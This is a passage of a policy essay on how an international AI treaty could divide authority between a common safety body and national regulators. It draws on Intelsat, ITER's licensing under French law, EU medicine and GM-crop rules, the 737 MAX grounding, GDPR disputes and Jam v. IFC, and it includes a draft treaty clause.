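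A country's vote helps it least when a fault appears after a model is released. The draft's list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model but not when to withdraw one. If withdrawal needed only a simple majority, the US could decide it alone, and New Zealand could not get a faulty model withdrawn without US support, even if every other country agreed.

Enforcement would also be uneven, so a rule that the board alone decides would bind small members more tightly than the largest one. The draft makes enforcing the organisation's agreements a major decision, so if an American regulator refused a model that the board had released, the US could block any penalty against itself. If New Zealand's regulator did the same, its government would need allies to avoid a penalty.

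### How much of Intelsat countries controlled

Intelsat itself began with similar voting rules and later moved away from them. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US started with 60.1% of the votes in 1964 and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. Important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members. For some decisions, including those on budgets and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so they and the US could then pass these decisions, and the European members could only delay them.

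Intelsat's permanent rules, agreed in 1971 and in force from 1973, considerably reduced American power. No governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes between them, or all but three governors, whatever their shares. The US could no longer pass a decision with only one ally, and the others could outvote it if they were nearly unanimous. MacAskill's draft has no equivalent of the second route, so nobody could approve a release over an American objection.

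Intelsat's board decided how to build and run the satellites and what to charge for using them. But a satellite is of little use to a telephone company without a ground station, a large antenna that exchanges signals with the satellite. As Forethought points out, other countries had to build ground stations or let American companies build them, so Intelsat could not have reached those countries without some form of consent.

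The treaty gave each country a formal way to control access to Intelsat's satellites from its territory. Each government either signed an operating agreement itself or chose one telecommunications body, called its signatory, to sign it. In most countries the signatory was the state post and telephone office, but in the United States it was Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose. Only the signatory could apply to Intelsat for approval of a ground station in its country or for satellite capacity there. Domestic law governed the signatory's relationship with its government.

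A country that didn't want a particular Intelsat service could tell its signatory not to apply for it, or refuse to license the ground station, without having to regulate the satellite. The international body alone made the decisions about Intelsat's satellites, but countries kept control over whether to use a service.

An AI model used over the internet needs no ground station, so an AI treaty that copied Intelsat's board but not its signatories would give countries less control than Intelsat's members had. The treaty could restore some of that control by requiring the developer to supply each country through one authorised local operator. Even a small country might then have a veto in practice, though the treaty didn't formally grant one.

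Intelsat's governors represented its signatories, the telephone offices and companies that had invested in the system and wanted to use it. The American government gave Comsat instructions on some matters of public policy but normally left commercial decisions to the company. If finance ministries or national investment funds represented countries on an AI developer's board, the board might vote without hearing a medicines agency's doubts.

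### What the American regulator required in 1997

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications in the US, had the most opportunities to test the limits of Intelsat's independence. Its *Amendment of the Commission's Regulatory Policies to Allow Non-U.S. Licensed Space Stations* (1997) set out terms on which foreign satellite systems could serve American customers. The FCC would not require a second licence for satellites that another country had licensed, but it would license the American ground stations that used them.

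Intelsat didn't fit this scheme because no country had licensed its satellites. The FCC also found that world trade rules didn't require the US to admit Intelsat, since those rules covered suppliers from member countries and a treaty organisation belonged to no single country. The FCC was therefore free to set its own terms.

Courts had held that Comsat shared Intelsat's immunity from lawsuits when it acted as signatory. To sell services within the US over Intelsat's satellites, Comsat first had to waive that immunity, including for suits under competition law, except when it was carrying out the American government's instructions. It then had to show that the service would promote competition and otherwise serve the public interest. The FCC could refuse if it found no other way to deal with the risks to competition.

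The FCC was more cautious about international calls. It continued to judge Comsat's applications case by case, because satellites were the only link between the US and many other countries, and stricter rules could have made those countries harder to reach.

In the order, the FCC used its control over Comsat, a local company, to decide what Intelsat could sell inside the US, and it made a waiver a condition of entry. It did not claim the power to license or fine Intelsat itself. A member state could treat an AI developer's local distributor in the same way, unless the treaty prohibited it. Comsat had a strong reason to accept because it wanted American customers, but an AI developer with no competitors might decline to supply a small country that demanded a waiver.

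### Competition, the ORBIT Act and privatisation

By 1997 Intelsat was losing its dominance. The 1971 agreement had required members to consult it before using a separate international satellite system, partly to prevent "significant economic harm" to Intelsat's own system. The law professor Katkin (2005), in *Communication Breakdown?*, calls this a veto but doubts that Intelsat could have enforced it. The agreement's text provides only for recommendations, and Intelsat consented to several regional systems, starting with Europe's in 1979.

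The US, Intelsat's most powerful member, challenged its authority in November 1984, when President Reagan determined that the country needed separate satellite systems. Two months later Intelsat adopted a resolution urging members not to take part in separate systems between the US and Europe, and every member except the US supported it. The FCC authorised a separate system anyway, and the first privately owned American satellite for international services was launched in 1988. By 1999, according to Katkin, more than 200 commercial satellites were in the same kind of high orbit, and Intelsat owned 17 of them. Undersea fibre-optic cables had also taken much of its telephone traffic.

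Competitors now objected to privileges that had mattered less when Intelsat had few rivals. It paid no national taxes, and nobody could sue it without its consent. Some signatories also licensed satellite operators in their own countries, which gave them a reason to keep Intelsat's rivals out. Intelsat's own managers wanted to raise money from public investors and change prices faster, which was difficult with more than 140 member countries. In 1999 the members resolved to turn Intelsat into a private company.

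Congress acted before they had finished. The Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act (ORBIT Act), which became law in March 2000, barred Intelsat from expanding its services to and from the US until it had privatised on terms that Congress set. The new company had to be an ordinary commercial company under a single country's law, without Intelsat's immunities. If Intelsat missed the deadlines, it could lose the American market for everything except certain core services such as ordinary telephone calls. A congressman who supported the Act called this threat "leverage".

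Supporters of a single international decision want a treaty to prevent actions like the ORBIT Act, with which the US used access to its market to reshape an organisation that belonged to more than 140 members. Intelsat's treaty didn't prevent this, so another treaty may not either. The US could apply this pressure because it accounted for over 30% of Intelsat's traffic. A small country that passed the same law would probably have had little effect.

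Until August 2000, Intelsat was, in the words of the FCC's announcement, "not subject to any national licensing authority". That month, in *Applications of INTELSAT LLC For Authority to Operate* (2000), the FCC granted the new company, Intelsat LLC, licences for 17 existing satellites and 10 planned ones, to take effect on privatisation. Privatisation began in July 2001.

The FCC had to accept most of Intelsat's existing system, which Intelsat had designed before many of the FCC's technical rules existed. The FCC waived several of these rules because enforcing them on the existing satellites would have been too expensive and could have interrupted service. A regulator that gained authority over an AI model only after hospitals and banks already depended on it might face the same difficulty.

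### Whether Intelsat's independence failed

The arrangement seems mostly to have ended with the monopoly. Forethought attributes privatisation largely to competition and to the end of the Cold War, during which the US had a political reason to serve developing countries. In 1999 Intelsat's board listed seven reasons why it could not continue as a treaty organisation, including slow decisions and its owners' unlimited liability. All seven concerned its ability to compete or raise money, not faulty satellites that a national licence would have caught.

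Space law also helps explain why the FCC issued the licences when it did. Under the Outer Space Treaty, a state must authorise and supervise its private operators, as von der Dunk explains, whereas an international organisation shares responsibility with its members. When Intelsat became a company, some country had to supervise it. The licences therefore aren't evidence that operating without one had caused harm.

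Intelsat's privatisation also supports the worry about host countries. Licensing of its satellites passed to the US rather than being shared among all the members, and some developing countries feared that the US might use this new authority to cut off governments it disliked. The members kept a small treaty organisation to ensure that the company continued to serve poorer countries. Katkin considered the danger of a US cutoff remote, partly because American law protected worldwide service, but Congress could change that law.

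A treaty that banned other developers would remove the competition that ended Intelsat's independence. MacAskill's draft would not remove it entirely, because members could still train large models with the organisation's approval. A private company whose medical model had to satisfy every national regulator would object if the international developer's model were exempt, much as Intelsat's rivals objected to its immunities. A complete monopoly would have no such rivals, but customers unhappy with a model would have no other supplier.

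A larger problem for this view is that Intelsat's independence covered much less than an AI developer's would. Its satellites relayed calls and television pictures, and its direct customers were mostly telephone companies. National law still applied to those companies and to what broadcasters showed. A faulty satellite could cut off a call between a doctor and a patient, but it could not misdiagnose the patient, as an AI model could. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that countries can share a system that none of them licenses, but weak evidence that they would let such a system into their hospitals without checking it themselves.

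## The view that authority should be divided between the treaty body and national regulators

On this view, a hospital or bank could use a model only after both the treaty body and the national regulator had approved it. The treaty body would decide whether the model was safe to release, considering only dangers that cross borders, such as the model helping someone design a virus or break into computer networks. National regulators would decide questions that depend on their own law and conditions, such as whether a bank may use the model to turn down loans.

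### Why two bodies should decide

Authority is divided according to who would suffer from a mistake. Wrongly releasing a model can endanger every country, whereas a regulator that wrongly keeps a loan-assessment tool out of its country's banks mostly harms borrowers there. A country should therefore be able to refuse a model that the treaty body has cleared, but not to allow the release of one that the body has refused.

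Authority is also divided according to who has the relevant knowledge. Testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon requires rare expertise and often secret information. The results are themselves dangerous, because a criminal could use a record of the questions that produced a workable recipe. It is safer for one office to hold that record than for a hundred regulators to hold copies.

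The knowledge useful for regulating lending is local. A banking regulator in Nairobi knows how Kenyans without payslips prove their income and what Kenyan law counts as discrimination. The treaty body's staff could not learn as much about every member state.

Governments might also find such a treaty easier to join. They would give up only the decisions that no country can make effectively alone, and their parliaments would keep control of hospitals, schools and courts.

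The treaty's drafters could divide authority by subject, listing the fields in which national law governs the organisation. Alternatively, they could make the common approval valid everywhere and list the grounds on which a country may depart from it.

### Dividing authority by subject: ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France that seven members are building together: China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Its core is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped steel vessel in which magnets confine extremely hot gas so that atomic nuclei fuse. The experiments will use large amounts of tritium, which is radioactive, and people living nearby would be among the first harmed by an accident.

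Article 14 of ITER's founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), requires the organisation to obey French law on licensing, nuclear safety, nuclear materials, radiation, the health and safety of workers and the public, the environment, and security against malicious acts. Under Article 12, the organisation's immunities do not reduce this duty. The other six members cannot outvote the host on these matters, because council decisions on them need Euratom's agreement.

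Without Article 14 of ITER's founding treaty, French nuclear law would probably not have bound the organisation. Grammatico-Vidal, in *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation*, explains that ITER follows French law only where the treaty provides for this or where ITER has accepted that law in a contract. CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the Franco-Swiss border, has no such article. It is not a nuclear operator under French law, but it agreed with France in 2000 to provide equivalent safety guarantees.

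A headquarters agreement between France and ITER, which France published in *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (2008), lets the French authorities inspect ITER and act if they think it is breaking the rules. The agreement initially provided for five to ten nuclear safety inspections a year, with more if inspectors found something wrong. When the authorities suspect a breach, they tell ITER what to correct. If the two sides find no solution by the deadline, France can impose temporary measures, which in an emergency may include shutting down the installation. France can act immediately if the risk is serious and imminent.

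ASN, then France's nuclear safety regulator, approved ITER's design in 2012, and a decree that November authorised the organisation to create the installation. A year later ASN set a hold point, a stage at which work must stop until the regulator allows it to continue. Perrier (2022), who was ITER's head of safety, explains in *The next step in ITER licensing* that ITER could not weld the first two sections of the vessel together until ASN agreed. ITER considered the welding irreversible.

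ITER asked for permission in February 2021. ASN declined in a letter of 25 January 2022, *Iter INB no 174* (2022). ITER expected the machine to produce more neutrons than its design allowed for, and its radiation maps did not show that workers would be safe. It had not finished designing the shielding, which would add to the load on the concrete slab under the machine. Its model of the building left out recent design changes and visible defects, such as the slab coming away from some of its earthquake bearings. The first two sections of the vessel also had the wrong dimensions, so ASN could not be sure the planned welding would work.

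ASN urged ITER to settle the design, review it thoroughly with outside help, and then apply again with a complete new file instead of only correcting the old one. In the meantime, ITER was to make no hard-to-reverse changes to the misshapen sections.

Perrier called this a request for further clarification and said it had not yet affected the schedule. ITER hoped to supply the key answers by mid-2022. According to ASN, ITER installed the first section that May but removed it in 2023 for repairs. Corrosion had also cracked cooling pipes, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that engineers had to replace about 23 kilometres of them.

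ITER announced a new schedule in July 2024. It dropped a brief test planned for 2025 and now expects to start research in 2034. Experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel that should produce large amounts of energy, slipped from 2035 to 2039. ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) attributes the delay to the pandemic, difficult components, poor quality and optimistic planning, and doesn't mention the regulator. But Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* (2024) includes the regulator's pause as a cause, and a set of slides, *IBF2025 ITER BASELINE* (2025), lists "issues with regulator".

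The pause probably doesn't account for most of the delay. ITER acknowledged in October 2020, more than a year before ASN's letter, that it could not meet the 2025 date, and it would have had to repair the vessel and pipes anyway.

ITER now plans to prove the machine's safety in stages, using what it learns from early experiments to justify later ones. ASN found this appropriate for an exploratory project, but warned that ITER might complete one stage and then be unable to show that the next was safe. An AI developer that expanded access to a model in stages would take a similar risk.

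In 2025 ASN merged with its technical support institute to form ASNR. ASNR's report on that year confirms that ITER still needs permission to assemble the vessel and planned to apply in 2026. ITER has meanwhile continued to lower the sections into position, a step it has already shown it can reverse. It placed the seventh of nine on 25 and 26 November 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The last two should follow by mid-2027, ahead of the 2024 schedule.

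The French regulator, ASNR, also agreed to exempt ITER's vessel from the rules on pressurised equipment in *Décision nº 2026-DC-042* (2026), because magnetic forces matter far more to the vessel's design than the pressure of its coolant. In return, ITER must have an outside body check the vessel's manufacture and installation, and set a limit on defects in the welds. The vessel remains under nuclear safety supervision, as ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026) confirms.

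ITER is good evidence that an international organisation can do difficult research under one country's regulator, but weaker evidence about regulating products used in many countries. Article 14 protects people near a site in France and gives no role to regulators in India or Japan. An AI treaty that copied it would let the country with the data centres apply its rules on fire, pollution and safety at work, but would not protect hospitals and banks elsewhere. The drafters would have to require the developer to follow national law in every country where people use the model, and list the fields covered, such as medical safety, lending and consumer protection.

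ASN's letter also shows that authority over one subject can extend to others. ASN was responsible for nuclear safety, but it asked for a review of the whole design because the shielding affects the machine's weight and the weight affects the foundations. Although ITER can redesign its machine for one regulator, an AI developer could not retrain a model to meet the conflicting demands of fifty. National regulators would therefore do better with the power to restrict the model in their own countries than with the power to order changes to it.

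National regulators could still use hold points, which are stages a project can't pass without the regulator's consent. A medical regulator, for example, might let three hospitals try a tool and require its own consent before any others bought it. In AI, the strongest case for a hold point is before a model's weights are published, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Publication affects every country, so the treaty body would decide whether to allow it.

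### Common approval with national exceptions

Dividing authority by exception is more common. The EU does it for medicines and genetically modified crops, and nearly every country does it for aircraft.

| | Medicines in the EU | GM crops in the EU | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the common approval | The European Commission, on the European Medicines Agency's advice | The EU, after a common risk assessment | The aircraft's country of registration |
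| When a country may depart from it | When it must act urgently to protect health or the environment | Before approval, for any reason if the company does not object; after approval, on listed grounds other than safety | When the certificate falls below international standards; a country may also close its airspace for public safety |
| How fast | At once, with notice by the next working day | After approval, the country must give the Commission 75 days' notice | At once in an emergency |
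| Who reviews the departure | The agency and the Commission, whose final decision replaces the country's suspension | The Commission can comment, and courts can rule | The council of the UN's aviation agency, with a right of appeal |

For medicines, the common decision replaces national approval. The European Medicines Agency has 210 days to give its opinion, excluding the time a company spends answering questions. The European Commission's authorisation then covers every EU country. Governments still decide what their health services buy and can apply national bans on contraceptives or drugs that cause abortion.

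In March 2021 several governments paused AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of rare blood clots, including Denmark on 11 March and Germany, France and Italy on 15 March. The European Medicines Agency concluded on 18 March that the benefits outweighed the risks, and Germany, France and Italy resumed within days. In April the agency listed the clots as a very rare side effect, and Denmark, which had other vaccines, dropped AstraZeneca's vaccine from its programme. The quick common review settled most of the disagreement without forcing Denmark to use the vaccine.

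An EU country can ban the growing of an approved GM crop for reasons other than safety, and the ban can last, whereas it can suspend a medicine only for safety and only until the Commission decides. Before 2015, a country needed new evidence of risk to ban a crop, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2015/412*. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/412 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) left risk assessment with the EU but let each country decide whether its farmers could grow the crop.

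While an application is pending, a country can ask the company to exclude its territory. The Conversation's *GM crops an uneasy truce hangs over Europe* explains that the country need not give reasons if the company does not object. After approval, the country can still opt out on grounds such as land use, agricultural policy or social and economic effects.

By October 2015, 17 of the EU's 28 countries had used the new power to opt out of GM crop cultivation, along with four regions in two others, according to World Grain's *19 E.U. nations opt out of GM crop cultivation*. Germany asked companies to exclude it from all their pending applications, and no company objected, according to BVL's *National prohibitions*. Only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, was approved for cultivation at the time, and farmers grew it in five EU countries.

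The companies may have accepted these requests because they expected to sell little seed in the countries that made them. An AI developer would lose more if a large country opted out. If countries could opt out without giving reasons, the common approval would settle little beyond whether a model is safe, though governments may want that for uses such as teaching or criminal sentencing.

Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, requires countries to accept one another's airworthiness certificates if the certificates meet international minimum standards. In practice, countries also rely on the regulator in the manufacturer's home country, which for Boeing is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

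That reliance broke down in March 2019. A Boeing 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia the previous October, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March. The two crashes killed 346 people. China grounded its MAX aircraft the next day, while the FAA told other regulators that the aircraft was still airworthy. The EU's and the UK's regulators banned it on 12 March, and the FAA grounded it on 13 March. Investigators found that in both crashes a faulty sensor reading had caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly.

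The first regulators to act did so after seeing two similar crashes, although they had not found this fault themselves. They did not wait for the FAA to accept that it might have approved an unsafe aircraft. An AI treaty would need an emergency exception because the body that cleared a model might also be slow to accept its mistake, especially if it belonged to the organisation that built the model.

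The common approval did not automatically apply again when the FAA cleared the MAX to fly in November 2020. The EU's regulator carried out its own review and cleared it in January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed flying passengers on it only in January 2023. Airlines could use other aircraft in the meantime, which made it easier for regulators to be cautious.

### A clause for an AI treaty

A treaty could combine these rules. In the draft below, the safety office is a part of the treaty organisation whose staff assess models but do not build them.

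1. The developer may release a model only after the safety office has cleared it for dangers that cross borders. A country may apply stricter rules at home. It may not authorise a model that the office has refused, or make the developer remove a protection that the office requires.
2. Once the office has cleared a model, the developer must give national regulators the full test results in confidence. The office may withhold details that would help someone make a weapon, but it must describe what it has withheld and let an inspector with security clearance read it on site.
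3. National regulators then have 60 days to restrict the model. After that, companies may offer it for any use that national law allows, and a regulator needs new evidence or a new law to restrict it.
4. A country may restrict the model if:
   - (a) a use would break a national law that applies equally to other suppliers;
   - (b) the model works worse with the country's population, languages or equipment;
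   - (c) the country lacks something that safe use requires, such as trained staff; or
   - (d) its legislature has decided to keep AI out of a particular activity.
5. The country must give written reasons and choose the narrowest restriction that deals with the problem.
6. If a country has evidence of serious harm, it may suspend the model, or one use of it, at once. It must tell the safety office by the next working day, and the office must alert the other members. The suspension ends after 30 days unless the country asks the review panel to extend it, in which case it continues until the panel decides.
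7. The developer or any member state may challenge a restriction before a panel of five experts, none of whom works for the developer or the country concerned. The panel must decide within 45 days, and the restriction applies until then. The panel may overturn a decision under ground (d) only if it treats the developer worse than other suppliers.
8. Existing restrictions carry over to new versions of a model. Urgent security corrections take effect everywhere at once, and regulators review them afterwards.

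This clause would require countries to recognize the common approval, and paragraphs 4 to 7 would form a safeguard clause. The EU AI Act also has a safeguard procedure. Ground (a) resembles ITER's list of national laws, and ground (d) resembles the policy grounds for GM crops. The duty to report a suspension by the next working day comes from EU medicines law. The 60-day deadline is shorter than the 90 days in WHO's procedure because regulators would check only local matters.

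The deadline favours the developer, because the model can go on sale if a regulator does nothing. A small authority that was slow to read the file would lose its easiest chance to object. But if each regulator had to approve the model before it went on sale in its country, the countries with the weakest regulators would probably wait longest for it.

The panel also needs the power to settle a dispute when one side wants to delay. Under the ITER Agreement, members that cannot agree go to mediation, and a binding decision follows only if they consent to it. The headquarters agreement is stronger, because either France or ITER can demand arbitration. An AI treaty would need a similar right to demand arbitration, and someone other than the developer's board would need to choose the panel.

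### One model in Kenya and Japan

Suppose the safety office clears a general-purpose model, and regulators in Kenya and Japan receive the test results on the same day. Companies in both countries want to use the model to assess loan applications and summarise hospital records.

Kenya's banking regulator tests the model on 2,000 old applications from people who repaid their loans, half in English and half in Swahili. The model wrongly rejects 60 of the English applications and 140 of the Swahili ones. On day 50 the regulator uses ground (b) to ban lenders from rejecting anyone on the model's assessment alone.

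The developer challenges the ban on day 55, and the panel rules on day 95. It upholds the ban for applications in Swahili but finds no reason to extend it to English. Lenders can still use the model for Swahili applications if an employee reviews each rejection.

Japan's regulators raise no objection, so companies can offer both products from day 60. On day 130, after an update, two Japanese hospitals report that the summaries left out patients' drug allergies. The health ministry immediately suspends the model's use for these summaries and tells the safety office the next day. Banks can keep using the model.

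The safety office finds the same fault in other languages and alerts every member. Kenya suspends the summaries too, although nobody there has reported any harm. The developer corrects the fault in three weeks, and both countries lift their suspensions before the 30 days run out.

### Whether common and local risks can be separated

The main objection to this view is that many risks, like the allergy fault, would be hard to assign to either the treaty body or national regulators. The fault was found in two Japanese hospitals, but its cause was in a model that every country shared. An election is a national matter, but a model that can write persuasive propaganda in Polish can probably write it in other languages too, and the people using it against Poland may be abroad. Even a danger that all countries share can depend on local conditions. For example, a model that helps someone design a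 virus is more dangerous in countries where companies sell DNA without checking what customers order.

Both sides could exploit the uncertainty. The safety office could call almost any fault a cross-border danger, because copies of the same model run in many countries. A government that wanted to protect a local company could present its restriction as public policy. The GM crop rules give some reason to expect this. Countries that had needed evidence of risk could cite land use or agricultural policy instead, and it seems unlikely that their real objections changed as quickly as the law did.

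Supporters can reply that the treaty has to divide decisions, which is easier than dividing risks. The software fault in the 737 MAX was the same everywhere, yet each country could decide whether to let the aircraft into its airspace. With propaganda, the safety office would decide whether the model was safe for anyone to have, and Poland's election authority would decide whether Polish campaigns could use it. If either refused, the campaigns could not use the model, and nobody would need to settle whether the risk was common or local.

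The stricter decision would apply within the country that made it, unless it endangers other countries, for example by delaying a security correction. Paragraph 8 of the draft gives the developer priority in that case, and paragraph 1 prevents a country from weakening a common protection.

This answers most of the objection, but it works less well when a regulator can deal with a local problem only by blocking the whole model. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to teenagers who use it at home. There is no hospital or bank to regulate, and age checks may be easy to evade. Blocking the chatbot would also stop adults from using it for harmless purposes. The panel would have to weigh the teenagers' safety against the adults' convenience, a political judgement that five experts are poorly placed to make.

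National restrictions could also have much the same effect as a common decision. If thirty countries barred the model from their hospitals, the developer would probably have to change it for everyone, even though none of those countries could order the change. This would be good if the regulators had found a real fault, but bad if they had copied one another's mistake. The FAA came under similar pressure in 2019. When it grounded the 737 MAX, it cited new evidence from the crash site and satellite data, but most other major regulators had already grounded the plane.

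## Whether national law binds an international organisation, and who could enforce it

ITER must follow French nuclear safety law because its founding treaty requires it to. If an AI treaty had no such clause, a government that wanted to hold the developer to national law would have to establish both that the law applies to the developer and that a regulator or court can act if the developer breaks it. Immunity limits what regulators and courts can do, but officials often cite it as a reason why the law doesn't apply at all.

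Immunity from enforcement of a law has different consequences from exemption from the law itself. Suppose a Spanish hospital sends scans to the developer's model, the developer keeps copies, and a patient asks it to delete hers, but it refuses. If data protection law applies but the developer is immune, it has a duty to delete her scans, but nobody can enforce that duty. If its board later waived immunity, a court could hold it liable for the refusal. If the law never applied, a waiver wouldn't help the patient, because the developer would have broken no rule.

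### The dispute over EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data that has applied since May 2018, refers to international organisations many times without stating whether they must follow it. The question has long been disputed. The GDPR's definition of an international organisation includes any body that two or more countries set up by agreement, so an AI developer created by treaty would count as one. The law professor Kuner sets out two readings in *The GDPR and International Organizations* (2020).

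On one reading, the GDPR does not apply to international organisations, because it groups them with countries outside the EU, which have their own law and can receive personal data from the EU only on certain conditions. The EU must also respect international law, and an adviser to its highest court has written that EU law has effects outside EU territory only in exceptional situations.

On the other reading, the GDPR applies to an international organisation whenever the ordinary tests for its scope are met, subject to any immunity. The GDPR's list of exemptions does not include international organisations. EU data protection law often covers bodies abroad that have some connection with EU territory, and the EU's highest court has found that EU law can prevail over international law where fundamental rights are at stake. Some international organisations work for the global public good and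 others are closer to interest groups, which makes it less likely that lawmakers meant to exempt them all.

The European Commission has taken the position that the GDPR does not apply to international organisations, including those located in the EU, because they have immunity. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) quotes the minutes of a February 2019 committee meeting at which the Commission stated this position. Kuner finds the immunity argument unconvincing. In diplomatic law, immunity prevents enforcement but does not remove liability. For example, an ambassador who drives too fast has still broken the speed limit, even though the police cannot fine her.

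The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, was more cautious. In November 2019 it wrote that the GDPR applies "without prejudice to the provisions of international law", including those on the immunities of international organisations. Kuner calls this little more than a statement of the obvious, and it is compatible with either reading.

If immunity is a poor reason for thinking the law doesn't apply, the better one is the GDPR's own text, which groups these organisations with foreign countries. That reason would not carry over to a consumer law that covers anyone who sells to the public and never mentions international organisations. The case that the developer must follow the law, even if nobody can enforce it, would be stronger there than under the GDPR. (The EU AI Act has its own wording on international organisations.)

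Immunity may also differ between EU countries. Kuner notes that organisations outside the UN system usually get their immunities from agreements with individual countries, and that not every EU country has granted them to every organisation. In MacAskill's draft treaty, Germany and the Netherlands would be founding members and France would not. If France stayed out and granted no immunity of its own, a French regulator might be able to fine the developer when a German one could not. The French regulator would still need to find assets in France from which to collect the fine.

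### The objections of the UN and the Red Cross

In comments to the board, the United Nations (2022) argued that only its internal rules can apply to its handling of data, and that its immunity covers interference by legislatures as well as by courts. It cited a July 2018 diplomatic note in which the EU accepted that EU data protection law does not apply directly to UN organisations. It also relied on Article 103 of the UN Charter, under which members' obligations under the Charter prevail over those in other treaties, including the EU's. An AI developer outside the UN could not use Article 103 and would have to rely on its own treaty.

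The ICRC objected to the same draft guidelines because they seemed to treat international organisations like private companies based abroad. In its view, each organisation is in effect its own jurisdiction, where only its own rules apply.

Both bodies were worried mainly about the companies and public authorities they deal with. A European company that sends personal data to the UN must follow the GDPR's rules on transfers, so it may ask the UN to accept GDPR conditions in their contract. The UN calls this "indirect application" and considers it as unlawful as direct application. It asked the board to assure UN suppliers that they would not be penalised for such transfers.

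The dispute continued in 2024, when the United Nations sent the board a letter, *Impact of European Union Data Protection Law on the Activities of UN* (2024), objecting to two documents then in preparation: a model agreement for transfers from EU institutions, and draft standard contract clauses that would have let individuals enforce GDPR rights against the organisation under national law. The board's chair, Talus (2024), replied that organisations would not have to use the clauses, but that anyone subject to EU law must follow the transfer rules. She also noted that the board already accepts independent oversight by bodies other than national authorities and courts.

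EU bodies have since gone ahead with practical arrangements. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, published the model agreement in July 2024 (EDPS, 2024). In May 2026 the EDPS authorised an arrangement, based on that agreement, that lets the European Medicines Agency send personal data to a Council of Europe body with which the agency works on testing medicines.

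In July 2025 the Commission also found that the European Patent Organisation protects personal data as well as the EU does (McGrath and Campinos, 2025, *Joint statement by Michael McGrath and António Campinos*). Data can therefore move freely to that organisation. According to the EPO, the Commission had previously made such findings only about countries. None of these steps settled whether the GDPR binds the organisations that receive the data.

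An AI developer that wanted European customers would probably seek a finding like the patent organisation's. Without one, or another approved safeguard, the Spanish hospital could struggle to send scans to the model lawfully. The Spanish data protection authority could order the hospital to stop, whatever immunity the developer had. The Commission would in effect examine the developer's data rules as a condition of easy access to the European market.

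This control depends on a sender in Europe other than the person the data is about. The board's draft guidelines, which the ICRC annotated, give the example of a woman in Rome who types her details into the website of a clothing company in Singapore. The transfer rules don't apply, because she sent the data herself. The company may still have to follow the GDPR directly, since it is selling to someone in the EU. If she typed her symptoms into a chatbot run by the developer, the transfer rules again would not apply, and on the Commission's reading the rest of the GDPR would not either. A developer that dealt directly with the public could therefore be subject to less European data protection law than one that sold only to hospitals.

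### Pressure from funders and contractors

Kuner distinguishes hard enforcement, meaning orders by courts and data protection authorities, from soft enforcement, meaning informal pressure. For example, an EU agency might fund an organisation only if it complies with the GDPR, or a company might refuse to provide a service unless the organisation accepts a GDPR clause in the contract. Immunity usually protects organisations from hard enforcement but is little use against a funder or supplier that declines to deal with them. Kuner reports that organisations also worry that giving in to such pressure could count as a waiver of immunity.

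An AI developer would have several such partners. The governments funding it could attach conditions to their money, and its suppliers of chips, electricity and data centres could insist on safety or privacy terms. Hospitals and banks could ask for the same terms, but they would have less bargaining power if no other developer sold a comparable model.

Soft enforcement works better for broad standards than for individual complaints. A funder might require the developer to publish its test results every year, but it is unlikely to withhold €200 million because one patient's scans were not deleted. Soft enforcement also gives the most influence to whoever has the most money or the scarcest supplies, who may not be the people the law was meant to protect.

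### Jam v. IFC: immunity and commercial activity

In the US, a claimant may be able to sue an international organisation over its commercial dealings. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), a sister organisation of the World Bank, lent money for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India, on condition that the owner met environmental standards. Local farmers, fishermen and a village sued the IFC in Washington, where it has its headquarters. They argued that the plant had damaged their surroundings and livelihoods, and that the IFC had paid out the loan without ensuring that the owner met those standards.

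The case depended on a 1945 US statute that gives international organisations the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments. Foreign governments then had almost complete immunity, but the US began to limit it in 1952, and a 1976 statute now lets people sue them over some commercial activities. The IFC argued that its own immunity had not changed since 1945. It pointed out that international organisations, unlike states, need immunity to prevent one member's courts from interfering in the members' joint work.

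The Supreme Court ruled seven to one against the IFC in February 2019, as Perkins and Pei (2019) explain in *Jam v. International Finance Corp*. The majority read "same immunity" to mean that organisations' immunity changes along with that of foreign governments. It thought the IFC's fears of excessive litigation were exaggerated, partly because an organisation's founding treaty can provide for broader immunity. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought that complete immunity better served the statute's purpose of encouraging organisations to work in the US, and that organisations would now struggle to tell which of their main activities were commercial.

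A district court dismissed the claimants' case again in 2020, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal in July 2021 in *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021). The commercial exception applies only if the core of a claim concerns activity with a sufficient connection to the US. The IFC had made its lending decisions in Washington, but the plant operated in India and harmed people there. The court compared the case with that of an American who bought a European rail pass in the US and was injured by a train in Austria. Selling the pass was not wrongful, so she could not sue in the US. The court also rejected the argument that the IFC had waived its immunity.

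Selling access to an AI model is more clearly commercial than lending for development. Suppose the developer sells a scan-reading service to a hospital in Ohio and the service misses a patient's tumour. The sale, the error and the injury are all closely connected to the US, so the patient would have a good chance of overcoming the developer's immunity. An American regulator that sued the developer could presumably use the same exception.

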